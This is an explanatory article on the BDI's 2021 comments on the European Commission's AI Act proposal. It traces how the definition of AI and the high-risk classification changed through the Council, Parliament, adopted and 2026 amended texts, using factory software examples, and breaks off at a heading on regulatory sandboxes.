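# The BDI's 2021 position paper on the European Commission's proposed AI Act

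## The BDI, the Commission's proposal and the 2021 paper

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then amended and negotiated the text for three years before it became law in June 2024. On 8 November 2021, the Federation of German Industries (Bundesverband der Deutschen Industrie, BDI) published detailed comments on the Commission's draft. The manufacturers it represents cared most about what counts as AI, which industrial systems count as high-risk, and how the new law would overlap with the machinery law they already had to follow.

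### Whom the BDI represents

The BDI's members are associations, each the main representative of a whole industrial or service sector in Germany. Under the rules in BDI's *Members*, companies cannot join directly. The BDI's entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists 38 sector associations, representing more than 100,000 companies and about eight million employees in Germany. The BDI declared lobbying costs of roughly €9.55 million for 2025 and the equivalent of almost 39 full-time lobbyists. It was about the same size in 2021. BDI's *Our mission statement*, from the presidency of Siegfried Russwurm, who led the federation that year, gives 39 associations and the same totals for companies and employees.

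The BDI develops its positions in committees, of which it counted 17, with more than a hundred working groups under them, in a brochure for current and prospective members (BDI, 2021). Only member associations may nominate people to these bodies, and each association, whatever its size, may send up to three representatives to a committee. The BDI advertises this in the brochure as a way to turn one sector's concern into a demand of industry as a whole. The committee on the digital economy, telecommunications and media was responsible for AI and had a working group on AI and autonomous systems. One of its two chairmen, Gunther Kegel, ran the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs and was also president of ZVEI, the electrical industry's association. So a BDI paper on AI was negotiated between sectors, some of which were also lobbying under their own names.

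The draft AI law mattered to makers of machine tools, sensors and lifts because it affected their products. The machine builders' association VDMA pointed out in *Vorschlag für ein EU-KI-Gesetz* (2021) that the proposal covered AI in machines and classed some of it as high-risk, with strict obligations. VDMA wanted an EU legal framework for AI, but a much leaner one. The timing added to the sector's worries, because the Commission presented new rules for machinery on the same day as the AI rules, as its *Een Europa dat klaar is voor het digitale tijdperk* (2021) announced. Machine builders therefore had to read two drafts side by side. Manufacturers also use AI themselves. The BDI's examples from 2021 were modest, such as software that spots faults on a production line or sorts customers' e-mails.

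### How the proposal worked

The Commission aimed for rules centred on people, so that they could trust AI to be safe and to comply with the law, including fundamental rights. It set out this aim in the proposal's explanatory memorandum, which the Bundesrat (2021), Germany's upper house, printed in German. To achieve this aim, the draft classified AI systems by the risk of their use.

The Commission proposed banning a few practices, including "social scoring" of citizens by public authorities. Companies could sell high-risk AI systems only if the systems met detailed requirements. For some other systems, such as chatbots and programs that make deepfakes, people had to be told that they were dealing with a machine or looking at artificial content. For everything else, the draft created no new obligations and only encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

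Almost all of the dispute with industry concerned the high-risk class. A system could fall into this class in two ways. First, AI in products covered by the EU product safety laws listed in an annex to the draft could count as high-risk, for example if it served as a safety component. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Second, a system could count as high-risk if it was used for a purpose on a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing.

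Once a system was in the class, most of the work fell on its provider, the company that developed it, or had it developed, and put it on the market under its own name. The provider had to

- run a risk management process over the system's whole life;
- use training and test data of adequate quality;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- give users clear instructions and make human oversight possible;
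- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Before sale, the system had to pass a conformity assessment, a check against these requirements. After sale, the provider had to monitor it and report serious incidents. Users had lighter duties, chiefly to follow the instructions and monitor how the system performed. The draft allowed fines for breaches of most of these obligations, up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher.

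Manufacturers already knew this procedure, because the Commission took it from the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common model for product safety laws since 2008. Under that model, the law sets only general "essential requirements", such as that a machine must not injure its operator. European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, then write technical standards that specify distances, forces and test methods for meeting those requirements. A manufacturer who follows the relevant standard may presume that the product meets the law. Manufacturers check many products themselves, but others must undergo third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent organisation called a notified body does the check. The product then gets its CE mark and can be sold anywhere in the EU.

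Consider­ing a robot whose camera software halts the arm when a worker comes near, the proposal would have required more evidence from the manufacturer if that software counted as high-risk. Besides the usual evidence about brakes and guards, the manufacturer would have had to show what images the software was trained on, how often it missed a person and how an operator could override it. The draft added this evidence to the product's existing conformity assessment, so the manufacturer would still have gone through a single procedure.

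Industry liked the model. ZVEI endorsed the decision to build on the New Legislative Framework, although it criticised the draft's broad scope. The model is weaker when the technology is young, because engineers can do little with a requirement such as "appropriate accuracy" until a standard defines it in numbers, and in 2021 such standards for AI were largely missing. The BDI later used this as an argument for delay. In *Kernforderungen zur EU-Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023), it and the employers' confederation BDA asked for a transition period of 36 months instead of the draft's 24, partly so that standards could be finished and notified bodies could build up expertise.

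Some annex numbers changed between the proposal and the adopted Act. In the proposal, Annex I listed the techniques that counted as AI, Annex II the product safety laws and Annex III the sensitive uses. The adopted Act has no list of techniques. Its Annex I lists the product safety laws, and its Annex II lists criminal offences relevant to police use of facial recognition. Annex III kept its number. A 2023 BDI paper therefore refers to the product safety laws as "Annex II", while the BDI's 2026 comments on Germany's bill to implement the Act cite them as Annex I. In both versions of this annex, Section A covers products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly, and Section B covers products to which they apply only through the sector's own law. Some articles were also renumbered. For example, the transparency obligations moved from Article 52 to Article 50.

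### What the BDI published in 2021

The BDI's *Proposal for a Regulation on Artificial Intelligence* is dated 8 November 2021. On the publication page, the BDI describes the paper as "detailed comments on the draft regulation". It calls AI one of industry's most important technologies, argues that the rules will have far-reaching consequences for the competitiveness of European companies, and sees "considerable need for improvement in many areas of the proposal". The page does not name those areas.

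Searches of the BDI's website, the publishing platform Issuu and the Commission's "Have your say" consultation found neither the full text of the comments nor a BDI submission from the summer of 2021, when the Commission was collecting feedback. The evidence for the BDI's 2021 position is therefore the publication page and a BDI web article, *EU rules for artificial intelligence*. The BDI's papers from 2022 and 2023 set out its later positions.

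The web article has no exact date, but the BDI wrote it in 2021, after the proposal came out. It is friendlier in tone and more specific than the publication page. The BDI welcomed the Commission's "technology-open and risk-based approach" and thought that rules built on European values could give European companies an advantage. Its main complaint was that the definition of high-risk applications was too broad, so that less risky industrial uses would also have to meet the full requirements. It argued that this would discourage small companies and start-ups from developing industrial AI at all. It also wanted the draft to do more to promote innovation. The November comments probably repeated these demands at greater length, but the summary does not confirm this.

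In the article, the BDI also announced that it would press for innovation-friendly rules with the Parliament and the member states, the two sides that could still change the text. By November the member states were well into their work. Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper with Denmark's comments on Articles 1 to 29 and the first four annexes, gives 26 October 2021 as the deadline for such comments. Those articles include the definition of AI and the high-risk rules. The BDI published its paper thirteen days later, too late for the published paper to influence comments sent on time, though BDI staff may have spoken to ministries earlier.

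### From the 2021 paper to the adopted Act

The later texts followed in this order:

- 8 July 2022: the BDI responded to the draft report of the Parliament's two lead committees, for the internal market (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE). In BDI's *Comments on the IMCO-LIBE Draft Report on the European AI Act* (2022) it welcomed numerous amendments and still saw a need for "significant changes".
- December 2022: the Council agreed its general approach, the member states' negotiating position (the Council text).
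- June 2023: the Parliament adopted its own negotiating position (the Parliament text). Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then settled the final wording in meetings known as the trilogue.
- July 2023: BDI and BDA issued their nine core demands for the trilogue. Their short paper misdates the Commission's proposal to April 2022.
- 19 September 2023: the BDI published a longer paper for the same negotiations, *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023), edited by Polina Khubbeeva.
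- 13 June 2024: the adopted Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bears this date, as an entry in the Lobbyregister (2026) records.

In June 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. During the negotiations, the BDI was still calling for an end to duplicated rules for industrial AI.

The September 2023 paper is the BDI's most detailed text on the draft, but it may not show everything the BDI wanted in 2021. Under the heading "Nota bene", the BDI says it assumed that only points already raised by the Commission, the Council or the Parliament could still enter the law. It therefore compares the three versions article by article and names the one it prefers, or "none", but does not "flag again" the other changes it would have liked.

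A preference in that paper is thus a choice among a few options, and may differ from what the BDI would have asked for if it had been free to propose anything. For example, in July 2023 the BDI and BDA had suggested a transition period of 48 months for high-risk systems under the product-law annex. The September paper no longer asks for 48 months, but backs the Council's version and calls 36 months the "absolute minimum". Other passages cannot date from 2021, because they respond to ideas that the Parliament added later. The BDI objects, for instance, to an amendment that would have made high-risk systems record their energy consumption, a requirement that was not in the Commission's draft.

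### Why a match does not prove influence

The BDI was one of many German associations that commented on the proposal. Several responded in the last days of the Commission's feedback period, which closed on 6 August 2021. Bitkom (2021), which represents the digital industry, published its response on 4 August, welcoming the risk-based approach and asking for more precision. DIHK, the umbrella body of the chambers of commerce, followed on 5 August, and the digital economy association BVDW on 6 August. European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a joint statement by national AI associations including Germany's KI Bundesverband, also appeared on 6 August and called the definition of AI too broad. ZVEI commented in the same week and VDMA on 1 September. After the BDI's paper, two associations of business owners, Die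 Familienunternehmer and Die Jungen Unternehmer, published *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021) on 15 November. The German Bar Association followed on 25 November with a paper that Pingen (2022) summarised in *DAV Position Paper on Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal*.

The closest parallel to the BDI's comments is BusinessEurope's *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021), which appeared less than two weeks earlier, on 27 October 2021. It asked for a narrower definition of AI, high-risk rules consistent with existing product laws, and better access to test schemes for companies. The BDI belongs to BusinessEurope, as it notes in BDI's *BusinessEurope*, so some overlap is to be expected. If the final Act defines AI more narrowly than the draft, that fits the wishes of BusinessEurope, ZVEI and the European AI Forum just as well as those of the BDI.

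In its comments on the trilogue, *Zu den Trilogverhandlungen zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes über Künstliche Intelligenz (AI-Act)* (2023), DIHK wrote that many of its demands of August 2021 had reappeared in the Parliament's draft. That may well be true, but several other associations could have written the same about the same amendments.

Governments also had their own views. The Bundesrat warned in a resolution of 17 September 2021 that overregulation could slow innovation, and in 2022 the German government commented on the Council's second compromise text, provision by provision. Lobbyists may have shaped what these bodies wrote, and the BDI does try to influence policy. According to its mission statement, it measures its success by "the implementation of our positions in political reality". That gives it a reason to credit itself for amendments it welcomes, and gives outsiders a reason to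 ask for better evidence. Such evidence could be an amendment that reproduced wording found only in a BDI paper, or a negotiator's account of where a clause came from. Agreement between the September 2023 paper and the final Act is especially weak evidence, because by then the BDI was choosing among versions that the lawmakers had already written.

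## What counts as an AI system

The definition of an AI system determines whether the Act applies to a program. If a program falls outside the definition, its maker has no duties under the Act, even if the program runs a dangerous machine. Makers of programs that meet the definition may still have few duties if the program is low-risk.

Article 3(1) of the proposal, which the European Parliament (2024) reprinted beside its own amendments, contained two conditions. Developers had to have built the software with at least one technique from Annex I. The software also had to be able, "for a given set of human-defined objectives", to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influenced its surroundings. Annex I sorted the techniques into three groups:

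- machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data, for example with neural networks;
- logic- and knowledge-based methods, in which a program reasons over facts and rules that people have written down, as expert systems do;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (revising a probability as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods.

The Commission planned to update this list itself through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. A company whose software was not on the list therefore could not be sure it would stay off.

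### Three programs in one factory

Three ordinary programs from a metalworking plant show why industry objected.

The first is a machine controller that runs a press by fixed rules, all written by an engineer. It stops the press if the guard opens and slows the feed if the motor gets hotter than 80 °C.

The next program predicts when a cutting tool will wear out. Technicians have measured the wear on old tools, and the program finds the straight line that best fits their measurements, a method called linear regression. Suppose the line starts at 0.02 millimetres of wear and rises by 0.004 millimetres per minute of cutting. A tool then reaches a limit of 0.3 millimetres after 70 minutes, and the program recommends changing it.

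The last is an image classifier for detecting defects. Its makers trained a neural network on thousands of photographs of good and faulty parts, without writing down what a scratch looks like. The network estimates the probability that a new part is faulty, and the production line ejects the part if that probability is too high.

The classifier was plainly AI under the proposal. So was the wear forecast, because Annex I included "statistical approaches", although mathematicians have used its line-fitting method since 1805. The controller was a doubtful case because its rules are a form of recorded knowledge, but it hardly reasons with them, and the draft did not say how much reasoning a logic-based method needed. The condition about outputs did not exclude the controller, which also serves a goal set by people and makes decisions that affect its surroundings, so classification depended almost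 entirely on the annex.

ZVEI (2021) called the definition far too broad because it included purely statistical software and long-established data analysis. Abbou (2022), in *Statement by Daniel Abbou on the AI Act*, made the same objection to a German parliamentary committee on behalf of the AI association KI Bundesverband. Bitkom (2022) wanted to remove "statistical approaches" and "inference and deductive engines" from the annex. German business demanded more exclusions in a joint paper, Bankenverband's *Position Paper on the EU Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which the German Banking Industry Committee (2022) published on 11 May 2022. The paper proposed exempting linear models, established statistical methods and any algorithm without machine learning or self-optimisation, which would have excluded both the controller and the wear forecast.

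### What the BDI wanted

The BDI did not mention the definition of AI in its short web summary of the detailed November 2021 comments. Its web article from that year dealt with high-risk uses instead.

In *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation*, its paper of 19 September 2023, the BDI asked the law to define an AI system narrowly, as a machine-based system "with learning capability" that is meant to work with "elements of autonomy". It also wanted the law to explain autonomy and refer to machine learning. The BDI considered compatibility with the definitions of international organisations, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), paramount for companies active in several countries.

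These wishes were hard to combine. In 2019 the OECD had defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for human-defined objectives, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. It added that AI systems work with varying levels of autonomy. The OECD did not require learning, so an expert system that has never learned can meet its definition. If the EU had required learning, a company selling worldwide would still have had to deal with two definitions.

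The BDI's wording would have excluded the controller and included the classifier. The wear forecast is harder to place. Its program did learn two numbers from data, and the BDI's paper, unlike the joint paper of 2022, contains no request for an explicit exemption for linear models.

### The case for including simpler software

The main argument against a definition tied to learning is that rule-based software can do the same harm. A badly written controller can make a press crush a hand as easily as a badly trained neural network can. Similarly, an employer might score job applicants and deduct five points for every gap in a CV. This would put many mothers at a disadvantage, whether a manager invented the deductions or a program learned them from past hiring. If only the learned version counted as AI, the employer could also avoid the law by copying the learned deductions into fixed rules.

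The Parliament partly accepted this argument. It wrote in a recital, an explanatory paragraph that precedes a law's articles, that knowledge-based approaches, Bayesian estimation and decision trees "may also lead to legal gaps". It was especially concerned about hybrid systems that combine these approaches with machine learning.

Industry replied, in the joint paper in Bankenverband, that existing rules already protected consumers adequately, including when companies used AI, and that further rules would duplicate them. The Parliament's own recital also supports a technical reply. The Parliament was worried about systems whose outputs people can hardly understand or trace to particular inputs, but an inspector can read a controller's rules line by line. Requiring good training data is also meaningless for a program that uses no training data.

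This reply is convincing for the controller, because machinery law already requires the manufacturer to make control systems safe. It is weaker for the points table, because no product safety law covers software that ranks job applicants, and laws against discrimination mostly take effect after the harm, when a rejected applicant complains.

### How the definition changed

The table compares what the four versions of Article 3(1) required and how the three programs would probably have fared.

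| | Proposal (2021) | Council text (2022) | Parliament text (2023) | Adopted Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Three groups in Annex I | Machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches | None | None in the article; two groups in a recital |
| Autonomy | Not required | "elements of autonomy" | "varying levels of autonomy" | "varying levels of autonomy" |
| Inference | Not required | Required | Not required | Required |
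| Adaptiveness | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Possible, not required |
| Machine controller | Doubtful | Out | In under the article; out under a recital | Out |
| Wear forecast | In | Probably in | In | Open |
| Image classifier | In | In | In | In |

The member states narrowed the definition in steps. On 29 November 2021, three weeks after the BDI's paper, the Slovenian presidency of the Council proposed that a system using a technique from the annex should count as AI only if it also used "learning, reasoning or modelling". Bitkom welcomed this because using a listed technique would no longer be enough to bring a system under the definition.

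By December 2022 the Council had dropped the annex, moved machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches into the article, and left out the statistical group. It explained in its press release, *Council of EU* (2022), that it wanted clear criteria for distinguishing AI from simpler software. BusinessEurope had already called the Council's focused definition "highly positive" on 30 November. In *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), the US law firm Wilson Sonsini described the definition only as "slightly narrower".

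Wilson Sonsini's description is more accurate, because statistics had returned in the recitals. In a compromise text from mid-2022, the presidency counted "statistical techniques for learning and inference" as machine learning. It described learning as optimising a model's parameters from data, which includes fitting a line to wear measurements. In the recitals of the December text, the Council gave logistic regression, a closely related method, as an example.

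The same compromise text excluded the controller, because the presidency wrote that a system using only human-defined rules to carry out operations automatically should not count as AI. People write the rules of expert systems too, but these still counted as AI because they have an inference engine, which combines the stored rules and facts to reach new conclusions. A controller only executes its rules.

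In comments that the Council of the EU circulated in September 2022, Germany proposed removing expert systems, symbolic reasoning, and search and optimisation from the examples of logic-based approaches. It cited readability and the risk of misunderstandings, since European or national law already regulated processes on the list. It suggested no change to the paragraph on machine learning, which covered the wear forecast.

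The Council text included "elements of autonomy" and a reference to machine learning, as the BDI wanted. But it did not require learning, since a system could also qualify by using logic.

In June 2023 the Parliament did the opposite and removed all techniques from the definition. It defined an AI system as a machine-based system that works with "varying levels of autonomy" and can, for "explicit or implicit objectives", generate outputs that influence its environment. The BDI welcomed this definition because it was close to the OECD's. But the controller fits every part of it, since it stops the press automatically, has an explicit objective and changes its physical environment.

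The BDI complained in *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* that the article covered "any computer program that produces any output". This is somewhat exaggerated, because a program also needs some autonomy and an effect on its environment, but most industrial control software has both. The Parliament had put the limits in recital 6, under which learning, reasoning or modelling capabilities distinguish AI from simpler software. The BDI wanted these limits in the article itself, because recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding. It also wanted to delete "modelling capabilities", which it said many conventional programs have. The wear forecast is one such program, because its line is a simple model of how tools wear.

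The BDI's preference for "elements" over "levels" of autonomy probably mattered less. A "level" could in theory be zero, but the Parliament had specified in the recital that an AI system needs at least some independence from human control.

The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, and the EU negotiators adopted almost the same wording. Under the final Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that works with varying levels of autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", which again include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The Council's definition had included inference, but the Parliament's had not.

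This met the BDI's wish for international alignment and partly met its wish for a binding limit, because the article itself now excludes programs that infer nothing. The other limits stayed in recital 12, which excludes systems based only on human-defined rules for executing operations automatically, and therefore the controller. The legislators also kept "modelling" in the recital, against the BDI's advice. The recital names logic- and knowledge-based approaches alongside machine learning, so a system does not have to learn to count as AI.

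On 26 January 2024, the industry association KI Bundesverband (2024) still specifically criticised the definition. But it asked whether the failure of the whole Act might do more damage, because companies could then face months of uncertainty.

### The guidelines and the demand for adaptivity

Under the adopted wording, it is unclear whether the wear forecast counts as AI. The program derives its line from data, which suggests inference, but under recital 12 inference must go beyond "basic data processing". In guidelines on the definition published in February 2025, the Commission excluded some systems that can infer only in a narrow way, including basic data processing, classical heuristics (rules of thumb for finding a good solution) and simple statistical predictions. When discussing these exclusions, it mentioned linear and logistic regression as established methods. The maker of a plain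 wear forecast therefore has a good case that the program is not AI.

How far that case extends is less clear. If the maker replaces the straight line with a small neural network that predicts the same wear from the same measurements, the program's job and its risks hardly change, but it looks much more like AI. The Commission declined to draw up a complete list and left such cases to individual assessment. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the definition authoritatively. Banks and insurers, which use regression in much of their work, were still concerned with the question in April 2026. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act*, dated 23 April 2026, is devoted to Article 3(1).

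In the guidelines, the Commission also confirmed that adaptiveness is optional, as the word "may" suggests. In comments dated 23 February 2026 on the Digital Omnibus, the BDI (2026) proposed making adaptivity "an essential characteristic" of AI systems in Article 3, an amendment it listed as missing from the Commission's proposal. It described adaptivity as a system's ability to adjust its parameters or behaviour in response to new input data or changes in its environment. The BDI wanted to separate AI from "static software components" that product law already covers.

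Requiring adaptivity works badly for the three programs. Manufacturers often freeze an image classifier after training so that it behaves the same way in the factory as in testing. If adaptivity means changing parameters during use, a frozen classifier would no longer count as AI, although it is the clearest case of the three. If reacting differently to new input is enough, the controller also counts, because it slows the feed when the motor heats up. The BDI's 2023 wording avoided this problem, since a frozen network has still learned. Requiring adaptivity would also move the EU away from the OECD, which treats adaptiveness as something that varies between AI systems. The BDI had called such international alignment paramount.

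## Which industrial systems count as high-risk

Article 6 of the proposal set out the two ways a system could be classed as high-risk, through product law or through the list of sensitive uses. The Council of the EU's *DK comments on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) reprints the Commission's wording of both.

Under Article 6(1), an AI system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product covered by one of the listed product laws, or was itself such a product. In both cases, the law also had to require a third party to assess the product's conformity. EU law on pressure equipment, for example, requires an outside check of a boiler once pressure and volume exceed certain limits. An AI system that shuts off the burner when pressure becomes dangerous is a safety component, so it would be high-risk on such a boiler but not on a small vessel that the manufacturer may assess alone.

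Under Article 6(2), only the use counted. Every AI system intended for a use in Annex III was high-risk, however little it influenced the result. Most of the annex's eight areas, such as border control and the courts, have nothing to do with factories. Two do:

- **Critical infrastructure.** The entry covered safety components in the management of road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It could apply to a chemical plant that sells its surplus heat to a town.
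- **Employment.** The entry covered software for recruiting people, including screening applications. It also covered software for deciding on promotion and dismissal, allocating tasks, and monitoring and evaluating workers.

The employment entry affects any manufacturer with staff, though usually only as a user, unless it builds its own software.

### The BDI's argument

The BDI argued in a 2021 web article that the high-risk class was too broad. It said less risky industrial uses would therefore be subject to the full duties, which would deter small companies and start-ups.

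The BDI did not name any application that the draft wrongly covered. Its two examples of simple AI, fault detection and e-mail sorting, were not normally high-risk, because Annex III does not list them and software that checks finished parts for scratches usually has no safety function.

The employment entry supports the BDI's case better. Suppose a plant uses software to assign 200 shift workers to machines, matching open slots with available people who hold the right certificate. The Commission had listed task allocation without any qualification, so the developer would have had to meet the full set of high-risk duties for a fairly harmless tool.

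Another version of the tool might score workers on their predicted speed and likelihood of calling in sick, then give the best-paid Sunday shifts to those with the highest scores. A worker with a chronic illness could then lose income for months without learning why. The draft classed both versions as high-risk. The BDI was right to object to this for the first version, but deleting task allocation from the list would also have exempted the second.

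A CV-sorting tool is a weaker example. In the joint German business paper of 2022, published by Bankenverband, industry complained that the draft wrongly covered software that makes screening applications "more objective". Whether the software is more objective depends on its training data. If a manufacturer trains it on ten years of hiring in which nine out of ten apprentices were men, it may score applicants higher for hobbies and schools common among men. The duties on data quality and testing are meant to reveal such problems.

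German business has since shifted its position on this point. In DIHK's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (20 July 2026), the chambers of commerce accepted that CV screening and candidate ranking may justify high-risk status, but still wanted to exempt shift scheduling that only makes work more efficient.

The proposal's definition of AI caused part of the overreach. The Bundesrat warned in September 2021 that almost any small search or sorting algorithm would be high-risk if it was intended for a listed purpose. The adopted definition no longer covers a program that sorts applications by a fixed rule, such as by date of arrival, so the problem is smaller than it was in 2021.

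### What compliance might cost

The last step in the BDI's argument, that the rules would deter small companies, depends mostly on cost. The Commission estimated in its explanatory memorandum that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs would be roughly 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. Users would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight, depending on the use.

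The Commission relied on a supporting study that the Brussels think tank CEPS helped write. The researchers estimated the hours each duty would take and multiplied them by labour costs. They separately calculated the cost of a quality management system, the written procedures by which a company controls its development and testing. For a company without one, they put it at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance.

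The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, warned in July 2021 that a small company could face costs of up to €400,000, which is about the top of that range plus a year's maintenance. CEPS researchers objected that many companies already have a quality management system and would not have to pay the full amount.

The two estimates describe different companies. An established boiler maker usually has such a system and can extend it to AI, but a start-up with ten employees may have to build one and recover the cost from a few sales. If the start-up spends €200,000 and sells five AI systems, each must bring in an extra €40,000, compared with €400 for a competitor that spends the same and sells 500. The BDI's argument is therefore stronger for start-ups than for industry as a whole, although a cost forecast cannot show how many start-ups would give up a product.

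The EU later reduced this burden through an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). It lets small and medium-sized companies with no partner or linked enterprises meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way, which the 2024 Act had allowed only for microenterprises. Small companies, and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", may also use a simplified form for technical documentation.

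DIHK goes further and suggests considering a minimum threshold below which small companies would be exempt, arguing that a company's size can also affect how much risk its AI poses. That may be true of a small employer that uses a tool on twenty people, but the argument is much less convincing for a small developer, because a company with ten employees can sell a CV-sorting tool to thousands of employers.

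### The case for a broad list

Job applicants do not choose the employer's software and often do not know that it scored them. They also cannot see how it scored others, which makes discrimination hard to prove. This is a reason to check such software before sale, even if some harmless tools have to go through the same procedure.

The Bundesrat thought the list of high-risk systems was partly too broad and partly too narrow. To protect consumers, it wanted to add software that scores people for access to health insurance, health services or housing. It also noted that most providers of Annex III systems would check their own products. It thought an outside body should normally do this where serious harm or violations of fundamental rights were possible.

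In September 2023 more than a hundred civil society organisations, including the network European Digital Rights, opposed exemptions from the list and asked the negotiators to return to the Commission's approach. They objected that exemptions would let developers decide for themselves whether the rules applied to them. With a plain list, an inspector only has to know what a system is for, but to apply an exemption based on risk, the inspector also has to know how much the system influences decisions, which the developer knows far more about.

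### From a plain list to an exemption

The Council narrowed the employment entry so that task allocation counted only if it was based on individual behaviour or on personal traits or characteristics. This probably excluded the simple shift planner, although a forklift licence might count as a personal characteristic. The planner that predicts speed and sick leave stayed on the list. The Council also added some uses, including critical digital infrastructure and health insurance, according to ETCentric's *European Council Weighs in on the Artificial Intelligence Act*.

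The Council then added an exemption that could apply to any system in the annex. According to eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, a system was not high-risk if its output was "purely accessory" to the action or decision in question and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A 2022 draft that the Council circulated with member states' comments gave the Commission a year after the law's entry into force to specify such cases.

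ETCentric quotes the news site Euractiv as saying that a high-risk system would need "a decisive weight" in the decision. The Council's test was stricter for developers, because a system can influence a decision without settling it. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and the CV tool only suggests the order in which a recruiter should read the applications. The recruiter makes every decision but may stop after the first fifty. The ranking is then more than accessory, because it can keep the application in position 300 from being read.

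In its September 2023 paper, *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation*, the BDI called the exemption a "positive addition" and thought the Council's wording gave the clearest criteria.

The Parliament used a different test, under which a listed system was high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. That depended on how severe, intense, likely and lasting the harm would be and whom it could affect. A provider that believed its system posed no such risk had to notify the national supervisory authority and explain why. The authority then had three months to object.

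The BDI welcomed the link between high-risk status and the significance of the harm. But it said the definition of "significant risk" needed further clarification, especially for production and manufacturing, and wanted industry to be consulted on the planned guidelines. It rejected the notification procedure because providers would have to "wait for their confirmation". This somewhat overstated the delay, because the authority had three months to reply and had to do so only if it disagreed. Providers could sell before the three months were over, but risked a fine if their classification was wrong.

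The adopted Article 6(3) combines the two tests. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text with the 2026 changes marked. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. For this exemption, the provider must show that the system is intended to do at least one of four things:

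- perform a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicates among job applications;
- improve the result of finished human work, such as the language of a document;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating documents.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, such as by predicting their work performance or reliability. A tool that ranks applicants by expected performance profiles people, as does the shift planner that predicts speed and sick leave. Both are always high-risk, even if a manager makes the final decision. The simple planner can probably avoid being classed as high-risk, either because it falls outside the narrower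 entry or because it performs a procedural task.

A provider can rely on the exemption without waiting for an authority's decision, but it must document its assessment before sale, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. In its February comments, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the BDI welcomed the Commission's plan to abolish this registration. The legislators kept the requirement but shortened the form. Providers must still name the condition they rely on but no longer have to summarise their reasons, so outsiders cannot see how a company justified its claim.

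The exemption also remains hard to apply. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification were due in February 2026, but in July it was still consulting on a draft. DIHK complained that "material influence" was too vague. It was particularly worried about combined systems, such as one program that collects applications, another that extracts qualifications and a third that ranks the candidates. If the third profiles people, the other two might also count as high-risk. DIHK wanted companies that document their systems honestly to be able to rely on their own assessment, with penalties only for deliberate misrepresentation.

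In February 2026 the BDI was still asking for a review of Annex III to clarify some areas and remove others. Its examples were life and health insurance and the allocation of hospital beds. It did not mention the employment entry.

### What the BDI wanted for AI in products

The exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply to the product route. For that route, the BDI proposed in its 2023 paper that AI in a product should be high-risk only if it has "a direct influence" on the safety-relevant elements that make the outside check necessary.

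Under the BDI's proposal, the AI system that shuts off the boiler's burner would remain high-risk, because pressure is the reason the boiler needs an outside check. Suppose the manufacturer also builds in an AI camera that warns workers who come too close to the hot burner door. The camera is also a safety component, but it has nothing to do with pressure, so it would be high-risk under the Commission's text but not under the BDI's proposal.

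This would spare manufacturers some work on secondary functions. But a worker can be seriously burned whatever the reason for the outside check, and under some product laws it is difficult to say which part makes the check necessary, because a product such as a lift needs an outside check as a whole. Bitkom suggested a simpler limit, under which the product itself would have to be classified as high-risk or equivalent.

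None of the texts required the AI to affect the particular feature that triggered the outside check, as the BDI wanted. The Parliament's version came closest because it counted only outside checks that concerned risks to health and safety. This may explain why the BDI preferred the Commission's and Parliament's versions of Article 6(1) to the Council's. The Act adopted in 2024 did not include the Parliament's limit.

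The legislators brought back a similar limit in 2026. Under the new Article 6(1c), a product does not meet the second condition if it needs an outside check only because of other risks, such as interference with radio signals. This could help the maker of a wireless sensor with an AI safety function, but not the boiler maker, whose product needs a check because it could explode. The 2026 law also narrowed the definition of "safety component", but the camera remains high-risk because it still has a safety function.

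The legislators also confirmed that a manufacturer does not have to hire a notified body just because its AI is high-risk. If the product law lets a manufacturer follow harmonised standards and do the assessment alone, it can still do so, as long as standards or common specifications also cover all the Act's requirements for the AI.

### Regulatory sandboxes

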